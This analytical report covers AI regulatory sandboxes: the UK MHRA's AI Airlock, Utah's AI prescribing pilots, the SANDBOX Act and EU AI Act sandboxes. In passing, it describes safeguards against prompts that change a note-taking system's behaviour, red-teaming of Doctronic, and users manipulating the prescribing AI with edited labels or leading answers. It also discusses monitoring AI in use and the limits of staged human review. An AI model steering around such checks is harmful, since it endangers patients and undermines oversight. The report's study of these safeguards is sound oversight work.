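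About 40 developers applied during two weeks in autumn 2024, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). A product had to be new, potentially benefit patients, raise a regulatory problem and be ready to test. The MHRA interviewed nine applicants and chose five, one of which became insolvent before the pilot ended. The MHRA charged no fee, but it told candidates to fund their own tests and find their own data (*AI Airlock pilot cohort*). It also said that selection was not regulatory approval.

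### What "real-world" means here

The Airlock has three test settings. In simulation, experts discuss a product and invented scenarios in a workshop, and the software need not run. In virtual testing, the software runs on past patient data or synthetic data. In real-world testing, it runs in a clinical setting, but nobody uses its output to treat a patient. An appendix to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) states that "real-world" indicates retrospective or synthetic data and does not mean a clinical investigation. In the first phase, one test labelled "real-world" involved doctors asking a chatbot assigned questions.

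Some of the Airlock's testing is closer to shadow testing, in which a system processes real cases alongside normal care and nobody acts on the result. This can reveal messy data and unexpected habits among users, but not whether a doctor would follow bad advice or whether patients would do better. Those questions require live testing, in which the output reaches the people making decisions, as in Utah's pilots of AI prescribing.

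No product in either phase reached live testing on patients as part of the Airlock. Four of the eleven products, all in the second phase, stopped at simulation. The other seven ran on past cases, synthetic data, assigned questions or, in one case, real consultations in shadow mode.

### Three language-model products in the first phase

Philips brought AutoImpression, an early-stage tool that drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report, to the Airlock. Testing it properly would require a large and varied set of reports, so Philips asked whether one language model could write realistic extra reports and another could grade the summaries. Philips generated 4,000 synthetic reports from American hospital records. Two radiologists checked the grader's scores on 70 summaries and agreed with 84% of its scores for clarity but only 65% of those for completeness. The grader also gave higher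 marks to summaries that made recommendations, even inappropriate ones.

The MHRA warned that using one model to check another's work may reinforce the other model's errors. It also noted that the training data for the language model used in the tests included the hospital records, and that nobody had assessed whether AutoImpression's summaries were clinically accurate.

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds passages in approved UK guidelines and a language model answers from them. Doctors put 436 questions to SmartGuideline and 436 to ChatGPT-4o without knowing which system they were using. ChatGPT-4o produced 23 hallucinations and SmartGuideline none, although SmartGuideline's result is still consistent with a true hallucination rate of up to about one in 145. The test also compared a specialised product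 with a general chatbot, so it does not isolate the effect of retrieval.

An earlier version of SmartGuideline avoided hallucinations partly by giving no answer to 8.5% of questions. That figure fell to 1.1% after AutoMedica added drug information and made other changes. The tool could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, but it gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

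OncoFlow prepares breast cancer cases for hospital team meetings. It extracts facts from medical reports and matches them to treatment guidelines. The company tested whether simpler methods, which are easier to explain, could compete with language models. On 12,000 anonymised reports from a London hospital trust, hand-written rules did poorly, while the best language model extracted facts with up to 90% accuracy. In a survey of 16 clinicians, only one would have accepted a recommendation without reasoning. OncoFlow logs its recommendations, users' interactions and the source documents, each with a unique identifier. These logs cover several fields of a decision record, but the MHRA mentions no protection against later changes to them.

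### Monitoring AI after deployment

The fourth product bears most directly on checking AI in use. Newton's Tree built the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) to watch AI tools made by other companies. For a tool that reads chest X-rays, its dashboard tracks:

- the quality of the images going in
- the results coming out
- how often staff agree with the tool.

A new scanner would show up in the first measure, and a sudden rise in reported abnormalities would show up in the second. If staff almost always agree with the tool, it may be excellent, or they may have stopped checking its results, a problem known as automation bias.

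None of these measures requires the correct diagnosis, which may take weeks to establish, so the dashboard can update almost immediately. Without the diagnosis, however, the dashboard cannot show that the tool is wrong. A bad flu season would increase the number of abnormal X-rays even if the tool read every one correctly. An alert is therefore only a reason to examine some cases.

"Federated" means that each hospital keeps its own patient data and shares only trends. The hospital can look into individual cases, and the manufacturer sees anonymised trends for its own product at every site. The MHRA or NHS England could see combined trends across products and hospitals. This would give a regulator evidence that had not passed through the manufacturer. The FCA's AI Live Testing does not routinely provide such evidence. To settle a dispute about one X-ray, the regulator would still have to ask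 the hospital for the record.

Newton's Tree tried FAMOS on past X-rays in Leeds and Glasgow, with tools from two manufacturers and four readers at each site. It planned to include nearly 3,000 patients, but the MHRA published only interim results and mentioned 180 reviewed reports. The Glasgow images had twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery, as the Leeds images. The Glasgow images also fell into four clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals. An average for Glasgow could have hidden a problem at one hospital.

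The readers in Glasgow increasingly agreed with the AI, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. Leeds had three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, all working office hours. In its executive summary, the MHRA calls the Glasgow result "a pattern of over-reliance". According to the more cautious detailed account, the result may suggest automation bias, and a single reader could have caused the trend.

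The cautious version is better supported, because trainees might also agree with the AI more often as they get better at reading X-rays. To tell the difference, researchers would need to count how often readers accepted the AI's wrong answers.

The trial also did not settle how large a change should trigger an alert, or who should respond. If the threshold is too low, there will be so many false alarms that people miss the serious alerts. The MHRA suggested tiers, in which a small change leads to closer monitoring and a larger one to intervention. Workshop participants said it was often unclear whether the hospital or the manufacturer should act, and each side complained that the other did not engage.

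### The second phase

The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026. The MHRA received 51 applications and chose seven products, grouped around three problems: keeping a product within its intended purpose, measuring AI that reads laboratory samples, and managing updates.

| Product | Question | Main finding | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS, writes notes from consultations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? | Invented content can take notes outside the intended purpose | Virtual and shadow |
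| Safe Summarisation, drafts discharge summaries | Can monitoring control updates? | Monitoring results can decide whether an update goes ahead | Virtual and "real-world" |
| PANProfiler Colorectal, reads tissue slides | When is an update significant? | Guidance did not clearly classify an update that improved performance | Virtual and "real-world" |
| Nu, a weight-loss coaching chatbot | When does wellbeing advice become medical? | Function and context matter more than disclaimers | Simulation only |
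| Eye2Gene, detects genetic eye disease | How can a company monitor a tool with few patients? | Statistical changes may not matter clinically | Simulation only |
| DeepX AI, triages skin lesions | How can monitoring detect bias across skin tones? | A good average can hide poor results for some groups | Simulation only |
| Octopath, reads tissue slides | How should testers judge AI that sees more than experts? | Agreement with experts may be a poor measure | Simulation only |

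Octopath's developers told the workshop that it found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and that a molecular stain supported many of these detections. A test that counts every disagreement with a pathologist as an error can give a better system a lower score. The MHRA treated these figures as an illustration for discussion, so they are weak evidence that Octopath is better than pathologists.

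### TORTUS in shadow

TORTUS was already in use in UK clinics as a self-certified Class I device. It transcribes a consultation, and a language model turns the transcript into a note for the clinician to review. For the Airlock, the company ran real consultations through several versions of the system without changing the notes clinicians used.

The versions differed in two safeguards. The Shell checks each part of the note against the transcript and removes or rewrites anything unsupported. The Context Guardrail blocks improper instructions typed by users, such as a request for a diagnosis. Another language model then assessed whether any remaining unsupported text could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) gives the share of notes with at least one unsupported passage that could affect a clinical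 decision.

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Airlock's best evidence that laboratory tests can mislead is the difference between the company's results in simulated cases and in real consultations. The company had added a prompt designed to change the system's behaviour to every simulated case, so the Context Guardrail had many such prompts to block. Clinicians rarely typed them in real consultations, where the guardrail had no statistically significant effect. With both safeguards on, the rate of problems in the simulation was also half the rate the company found in real consultations.

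The percentages do not measure harm. For example, one flagged passage was standard advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given. The results also depend on the language model that judged the notes, and NHS England found in its work on Safe Summarisation that such a judge is not enough on its own. TORTUS designed the measure and ran the test itself. Its shadow system stored no clinical data, which protected patients' privacy but means outsiders cannot check the 580 consultations behind the figures.

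With both safeguards on, the transcript or the clinician's own input supported almost 99% of the text in real notes. Workshop participants warned that clinicians may check less carefully as they come to trust a tool like this. The MHRA therefore advises manufacturers to monitor how people review the notes as well as how the software performs, and suggests review time and the extent of edits as possible warning signs.

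### From findings to rules

The second phase also examined predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer agrees updates with an Approved Body in advance. A plan lists the permitted changes, the tests each change must pass and how to reverse it. NHS England's plan for Safe Summarisation covered changes to prompts, reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring. For example, the plan would block an update if the new model invented too many statements.

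The size of a technical change was a poor guide to its importance. For example, removing the requirement for a clinician to confirm DeepX AI's results would leave the model unchanged but could greatly increase the risk to patients.

Draft regulations that would give these plans a legal basis appeared while the MHRA was preparing its report. They cover only products that an Approved Body oversees. TORTUS certifies its own device, NHS England intends to do the same, and PANProfiler is in a category of laboratory test that the provisions exclude. So none of the three products that went beyond simulation in the second phase would currently qualify.

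The Airlock left most of its other questions to later guidance. The MHRA made 40 recommendations after the first phase and 31 after the second. They include clearer advice on which updates are significant, how to show that human oversight works, and whether to publish each device's intended purpose. The MHRA says its second report is not formal guidance. Findings also went to a national commission on AI in healthcare, which began work in September 2025, according to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). The commission has since published its recommendations for a new regulatory framework, but it drew on many sources, so the Airlock's influence on them is hard to isolate.

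The tests led to some product changes, such as AutoMedica's new drug information and a redesigned screen. Neither programme report describes a product that a company withdrew or a regulator refused because of the results. The MHRA has published more error rates and weaknesses than the FCA or the organisers of Singapore's scheme, so the Airlock is easier to learn from.

Independent checking was limited, despite the regulator's involvement. In the first phase, MHRA staff did not see the test data or review the products' technical files. In the second, the companies again ran the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results. Outside evaluators, the University of Nottingham and then the research agency Woodnewton, examined how well the programme worked but did not verify the products. Participants told Woodnewton that they valued the open discussion but wanted it to produce clearer guidance.

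The MHRA has £3.6 million for a third phase, which will last three years from April 2026. Technical experts had asked for 6 to 12 months of testing per product, compared with about five months in the second phase. The longer programme would also give the MHRA time to have an outside tester choose the cases and analyse the results.

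## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah's pilots, unlike the AI Airlock's tests, let an AI system's output affect patients' treatment. Patients can get prescriptions on the system's recommendation, while a state office supervises the companies. The state had already tried a similar approach with legal services.

### The legal services sandbox

In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court, which regulates lawyers in the state, began letting companies owned by non-lawyers sell legal help under supervision. Some gave advice through software or through staff without a law licence. Providers sent the court's innovation office regular data on the services they sold and the complaints they received. The office looked for three kinds of harm: customers got a wrong or unsuitable legal result, failed to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or bought a service they did not need.

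Complaints are easy to count, but they miss many of these harms. A tenant who loses a case may never learn that a better argument was available. Complaint counts have the same weakness in the prescribing pilots, because a patient who stays on an outdated dose for a year may not know that anything is wrong.

The court later narrowed the sandbox and asked providers to show that they served people who otherwise struggle to get legal help. It was still reviewing the scheme in January 2026. *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), from the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform, records that the committee discussed a draft report to the court that month, with the state's AI office attending. The committee wanted the report to make clear that the sandbox had never required a company to have a compliance attorney, a lawyer inside the company who answers to the profession's disciplinary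 body. The prescribing pilots are stricter on this point, because every prescription must carry a licensed physician's name.

### What a mitigation agreement does

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, cannot change a law or waive one by itself. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign each agreement. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

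The first term lasts up to 12 months. The office can now grant two 12-month extensions, for a total of up to three years, but Doctronic's agreement, signed under an earlier version of the law, allows only one. The law requires the office to audit participants and, before 30 November each year, to report its findings to a legislative committee and recommend any changes to the law.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
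|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days | Diagnose milder acne and issue a first prescription |
| Start | Signed October 2025, live January 2026 | October 2026 |
| First term | 12 months from signing | 12 months from launch |
| Medicines | About 190 common drugs | A few treatments applied to the skin |
| Excluded | Controlled substances, new prescriptions, changes of dose | Oral drugs, severe acne, under-18s, pregnant or breastfeeding patients |

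Doctronic's term began more than two months before the first patient could use its system. Nolla's term starts only when its product becomes available, which is better for a pilot that needs time to collect cases.

### The rules relaxed for Doctronic

Utah normally requires a licensed professional to authorise a prescription renewal. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the Division promises not to treat Doctronic's AI as practising without a licence as long as the company keeps to the agreed terms. All the parties signed the agreement, although its title still calls it a draft.

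The agreement also protects physicians who rely on the AI and only lend their name to a prescription, without dealing with the patient. The Division will not pursue them for unprofessional conduct over that renewal. This is hard to reconcile with the office's public FAQ, which says that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The protection matters little while a physician checks every renewal. It will matter more once the AI sends renewals to pharmacies by itself, because the physician on the label will still be responsible in name but will have less reason to fear for their licence.

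Patients can still sue. The FAQ says participants must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. The agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025 has neither clause, but the state later had the company clarify liability in its terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, bans such disclaimers and requires the company to submit its terms for review before launch.

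### How a renewal works

A patient who wants more blood pressure tablets from Doctronic goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or old label.
2. The software matches the names and checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription.
3. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working.
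4. It either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.
5. The pharmacist receives a prescription marked as coming from an AI system, and can query it with one of Doctronic's physicians.

The company promises to log "every decision point" and make the logs available for review. It must also use integrity checks on its software and information, but the agreement does not require that outsiders be able to detect a changed record. The agreement exempts the AI from a rule in telehealth law that patients must be able to get their medical records, so a patient who suspects a mistake would have to rely on other laws to see what the system recorded.

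The label on the prescription could help the state detect records missing from Doctronic's log. Pharmacies hold their own lists of prescriptions that came from the AI, and the state could compare their count with the log. This would not reveal requests that the AI turned down.

Doctronic sends the state a monthly report with the number of renewals accepted and refused, the physician agreement rate, complaints, known adverse outcomes and a redacted random sample of cases. The company draws the sample. The office says it verifies the key figures, and it later added outside validation of the reported data.

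### What the first months showed

The agreement has three phases. Physicians review every renewal before it is issued for the first 250 patients, and after it is issued for the next 1,000. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a public update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed and rated the risk minor to moderate at worst. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and convenience for some pharmacists.

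The state later released some figures. TechTarget reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, though the sample was small and the physicians worked for the company.

In slides prepared for the Medical Licensing Board, the State of Utah calls the results encouraging because reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and because the system was generally too cautious. The similar rates of agreement suggest that many of the disagreements were matters of judgement. Excess caution does not explain the 9% of recommended renewals that the physician disagreed with, which amount to six or seven of every 100 requests. In the second phase, the pharmacy would receive such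 renewals before any physician saw them.

Doctronic's original agreement lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum. In a related pilot for psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce requires a rate above 98% over the first 250 requests and above 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% is well below both thresholds, although the two pilots may count disagreements differently.

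### The Medical Board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, since the physician may need to change a dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, or notice that a drug has stopped working. It also argued that patients who keep renewing without such a review may spend months or years on an outdated or second-best treatment.

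The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), signed jointly with the AI office, said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It invited the Board to examine the data and comment on later proposals. It also complained that the 11 of 14 members who signed the letter had acted outside a public meeting.

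The state's reply gave a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not address the Board's concern about the later phases, in which the AI would act before a physician reviewed its decision. The American College of Physicians also argued that agreement between the AI and reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use alone. A reviewer who sees only what the AI asked the patient can agree with it and still be wrong.

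The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, examines part of this problem, namely whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's existing health record. The record might show a failing kidney that the patient forgot to mention. The slides for the Board later listed better requirements on health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

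Each group of medicines now needs 250 completed prescriptions and the AI office's approval before it can move to the second phase. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The Board set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and sees proposals before they are approved.

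The pilot therefore does fairly well on the criterion of whether checking changed a decision. The public documents do not show which changes came from the pilot's data and which from the Board's complaint. Physicians could have questioned flecainide just by reading the drug list, so the state might have avoided some of these changes by consulting the Board before launch.

### The security researchers' objection

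Outside researchers red-teamed Doctronic's system, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reported potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard limits stop the system from dispensing controlled substances.

This is a reasonable answer for an honest patient who wants more blood pressure tablets. It is weaker for someone who edits a photo of a label or steers the AI towards the answer they want, because that person is not a typical user. The identity check and the Surescripts search should stop many such attempts, and they are easier to test than an AI's judgement because they are ordinary software. But a ban on controlled substances covers only part of the risk, because many other drugs can hurt people, including the blood thinners on Doctronic's list.

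Doctronic's case rests largely on access to care. Its proposal says that nearly every Utah county has a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of its area, and that patients who run out of medicine get sicker. It also cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study, and planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days. The cost of patients not taking their medicines is also much larger than the cost of slow renewals, because people stop for many other reasons, such as price and side effects.

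### Nolla's first prescriptions

Nolla's AI does more than Doctronic's because it diagnoses the patient and chooses which treatment to start, but its range of choices is far smaller. Adults send photos of their face and answer set questions, and the software selects only from approved treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

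Bruce describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and finally checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a similar account, with daily reviews in the second stage.

The state's FAQ describes stricter rules for this type of pilot. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To move on, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, across hundreds of cases. The last stage requires a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases. Hundreds of cases would not fit a first stage of 100 patients. The state should clarify this, because the public cannot hold a company to a limit when official and press accounts of it differ.

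The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription in advance. The other pilots in this field would benefit from a similar rule, because it commits the regulator to a response before anyone has a reason to dispute it.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases before the Utah launch. Without the number of cases or the names of the reviewers, the figure is weak evidence of safety. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told ASCO AI in Oncology that people are right to worry about medical AI that nobody can control, and that the programme "was built to be the opposite". The narrow range of treatments is better evidence for his claim than the 96% figure.

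### What 100 or 500 clean cases prove

Staged release assumes that a good record under close review justifies lighter review later. Simple mathematics shows how much evidence a good record provides.

Suppose the AI makes an error in a share p of cases, independently from case to case. Each case is then correct with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row are correct with probability (1 − p)^n. If physicians find no errors in n cases, the highest error rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time. This rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and for large n it is about 3/n.

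| Cases with no error found | Upper limit if reviewers catch every error | Upper limit if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% |

After handling 100 cases without an error, Nolla's AI could still be wrong for about one patient in 34. That error rate may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes would cause irritation or delayed treatment, but it would be alarming for blood thinners.

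Serious harm is usually much rarer than error. If a system seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no such case among 500 patients. A pilot would need about 30,000 cases without serious harm to bring the upper limit on the rate of such harm down to one in 10,000. Neither company's early stages include nearly that many cases, so the state has to rely on other protections against rare harm, such as excluding dangerous drugs and high-risk patients.

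The last column of the table allows for reviewers who miss errors. If physicians catch only half of the errors, the AI can be wrong twice as often and still produce the same run of reviews with no errors found. Physicians may miss errors because they are tired or have come to trust the system. They may also all miss the same error. If the AI never asks about a certain symptom, and reviewers see only the AI's notes, 10,000 reviews may not reveal the problem. To find it, someone would need to check patients' full records or follow up on their health afterwards.

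The cases also have to resemble those that come later. Doctronic's first rule required 250 patients across about 190 drugs, little more than one per drug on average, so the AI could have moved to the second phase without handling some drugs. Counting by medicine group is a clear improvement. The drug list has at least nine classes, and if these are the groups, the whole list would need at least 2,250 prescriptions. But most of a group's cases could still come from one common, safe drug, and none from a risky one.

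Sampling in the last phase is better at finding frequent faults than isolated ones. If a software update caused 20 wrong renewals in a month, a random 10% check would miss all of them about 12% of the time, and a 5% check about 36% of the time. A single wrong renewal would most likely go unreviewed. Reviewing every complaint and every case a pharmacist questions, as well as the random sample, would catch more isolated errors.

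### Whose physicians?

The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's early cases worked for Doctronic, and Fadul is on the team that oversees Nolla's pilot. They have medical licences to protect and a duty to patients, so their approval is worth more than an ordinary employee's. But it is not third-party verification, and their employer needs a high agreement rate to reach the next phase, where it can issue prescriptions with much less physician time.

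The FAQ's phrase "two independent physicians" for each first-stage prescription may mean only that the two work separately. Separate reviews would help catch one physician's mistake, but the company could still be paying both.

The state has started to address this through partnerships with third-party evaluators, which the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* reported alongside the new pilots on 5 October 2026. According to the FAQ, outside auditing firms and academic health organisations review decision logs with patients' names removed and test the systems' limits. Nolla's agreement allows it to share data with auditors that the state has vetted.

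These auditors have better access than Advai appears to have in the FCA's programme, and the public can read the agreements that set out what companies must report. Without patients' names, however, the auditors cannot phone a patient or compare a log entry with a pharmacy's record. The state could make that comparison for them. It could also send outside physicians a random sample of cases without the AI's recommendation, to measure how often company reviewers approve something the outside physicians would refuse.

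### Federal law and the SANDBOX Act

Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before launch. The state correctly says in its FAQ that the agreements do not interfere with the FDA's powers, but that does not settle whether Nolla needs the FDA's permission.

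Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in Congress in September 2025. The bill would create a federal sandbox in which a company could ask to have regulations that hold back its AI product waived or changed, after describing the risks and how it would reduce them. The White House science office would run the scheme and could overrule an agency that refused a request. Waivers would last two years and could be renewed for a total of ten years.

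Cruz argues that many regulations predate AI and block useful products for no good reason, that companies would still have to manage risks, and that Congress would learn which rules to change. Utah makes a similar argument, and it is convincing for some rules. For example, requiring a human to sign a routine form may protect nobody.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that the bill would make safety rules optional for the companies they are meant to restrain. The length of the waivers supports this objection, because a company that operates under one for ten years has in practice been given a different law, and by then its customers and competitors will have adapted to it. Doctronic's trial, by comparison, has a first term of one year and a published drug list, and it needed a medical regulator's agreement. It is also a problem that an office whose job includes promoting the technology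 could overrule the agency officials who know most about a risk. A shorter limit on waivers and a veto for the responsible agency would make the bill much more like a test.

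## The EU AI Act's sandboxes and Spain's early trial

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to provide a regulatory sandbox for AI, but it offers companies much less freedom than the SANDBOX Act would. Under Articles 57 to 59, participants get advice, supervised testing and some protection from fines, but no general right to a waiver. Companies can also test high-risk systems on real people without joining a sandbox, under Articles 60 and 61.

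Suppose a small company has built a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act treats such tools as high-risk, so once the relevant rules apply, the company will need a conformity assessment before it can sell the tool. The assessment checks the tool against requirements such as those on risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. The company can carry out the assessment itself, as can the makers of most high-risk systems, so a sandbox may be the only time a public authority examines the tool closely before employers rely on it.

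### The law in late 2026

Member states originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Several states may share one. The European Commission's AI Office may also open its own, mainly for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. If the small company built its ranking tool on another firm's model, the company would normally go to a national authority.

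The amendments also postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for hiring tools. *Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, points out that they did not postpone the whole sandbox chapter. The delay gives the company less reason to volunteer, because until December 2027 it can sell its tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. A company that plans to stay in the market may still want early advice on what those requirements will mean.

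Few states were ready for the original deadline. Ahern (2025) examined their early preparations in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. By her August 2025 count, cited by Marcelin, only Spain had a working sandbox. Five states were setting one up, four had announced plans and 16 had not said what they would do. These figures add up to 26, one short of the EU's membership. There was still only one working sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*. Other European authorities offer sandboxes under different laws, as the CNIL does for data protection.

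Germany began with a simulated sandbox, which the Federal Network Agency launched in May 2025 and covered in a final report in March 2026. A simulation can show which authority should answer which question and how long the paperwork takes, but not how a hiring tool treats applicants.

The detailed rules also arrived late. The Commission adopted them on 10 November 2026 as Regulation 2026/2487 and published them the next day, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU legislation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the December 2025 draft, shows how it meant the sandboxes to work, though some details may have changed before adoption.

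### The hiring tool inside a sandbox

Under the Act and the draft rules, the company would go through four stages.

1. It applies to the authority, alone or together with the supermarket chain, and gets an answer within three months. The tool must not be on the market yet, unless the company is about to modify it substantially. The company can appeal against a refusal.
2. The company and the authority agree a sandbox plan. It sets out the aims, the end date, the legal requirements under examination, any use of personal data, the safeguards, and the procedure for serious incidents where the risks call for one. If the tool will rank real applicants, the plan for that test forms part of the same document.
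3. The company develops or tests the tool while the authority supervises and advises. If the tool turns out to rank women lower for no good reason, the company has to fix it. The authority can suspend or end the test if the company cannot reduce a significant risk.
4. The authority evaluates the project against the plan. It gives the company written proof of the activities it completed and, within two months, an exit report.

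Under the draft, authorities would choose participants partly by the legal difficulty of the project, how much other companies could learn from it, its public benefit, its novelty, and its "maturity and economic viability". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, objected to the last criterion. Its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026) say that authorities may find economic viability complex or impossible to assess, and that the criterion does not appear in the Act. The objection is fair, because an authority that supervises products has no special skill in predicting which start-ups will make money, and a company with a poor business plan can still raise an important legal question.

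### Personal data and protection from fines

European data protection law applies as soon as the company trains its tool on people's CVs. Article 59 of the AI Act makes a limited exception for sandboxes, where a developer may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if the system serves a substantial public interest in an area such as public health, energy, transport or public services. The developer must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must be insufficient. The developer must also keep the data in a separate, protected environment and may not use this processing to make decisions about the people concerned.

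A commercial hiring tool for supermarkets would probably not qualify under Article 59. A similar tool for a public employment service might, but only for developing and testing the software, so the article would not by itself allow the service to rank real jobseekers. The EDPS wanted the Commission to state that other sandbox projects still need an ordinary legal basis for using personal data. Otherwise, a company might assume that admission to the sandbox provided one.

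The authority cannot fine a company in the sandbox for breaching the AI Act if the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. But this protection may cover few breaches, because most of the Act's duties begin when a product goes on the market, and the sandbox comes before that.

The protection from fines matters more under laws other than the AI Act. If a data protection authority actively supervises the project and gives guidance, the Act bars it from fining a company that followed the guidance, even if the company broke data protection law. Lawyers dispute whether the Act can limit another regulator's powers in this way, because it is also meant to leave data protection law intact. The company should get the authority's position in writing before uploading any CVs.

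An applicant who suffers loss because of the test can still sue the company under EU or national liability law.

### The same tool outside a sandbox

Article 60 lets a company test an AI system in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, with less help. The company writes a test plan and submits it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products. The authority must approve the plan, but if it does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules out approval by silence. An overworked authority could therefore let a test begin without reading the plan.

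The company also registers the test in an EU database. Only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public, so a rejected applicant could not use it to find out which employers were trying such tools.

| | Real-world test inside a sandbox | Real-world test outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The authority selects the company and agrees the plan | The authority approves the plan, possibly by silence |
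| Time limit | Set in the plan | Six months, which the company can extend by another six |
| Guidance | The authority must provide it | No such duty |
| Protection from fines | Yes, for companies acting in good faith | No |
| Applicants' consent | Required | Required |
| Liability for damage | Remains | Remains |
| Final document | Written proof and an exit report | The company notifies the authority of the outcome |
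| Public information | Annual reports, and the exit report if the company agrees | The registration, if the company agrees |

Under Article 61, the applicants must give informed consent before they take part. The company has to tell them about the purpose and length of the test, their right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason, and how to ask for the tool's output to be reversed or disregarded. Applicants who withdraw can also ask the company to delete their data.

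Freely given consent is hard to get in recruitment because applicants want to please the employer, and someone who needs the job may agree to anything on the form. The supermarket could reduce the pressure by having an outside company collect the consent forms and by not telling its recruiters who refused. It would also have to consider applicants who refused on the same terms as those who agreed. Even then, the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. If older applicants refuse more often, the test will provide less evidence about age discrimination.

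The Act also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the tool's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A recruiter can easily discard a ranking on a screen, but that will not help a rejected applicant if the supermarket has already given the job to someone else. The safest design is to have recruiters choose first and look at the ranking afterwards, but this gives up most of the evidence about how they respond to the tool's advice. A compromise would be to let recruiters see the ranking but have a second recruiter, who has not seen it, review every rejection before any offer goes out.

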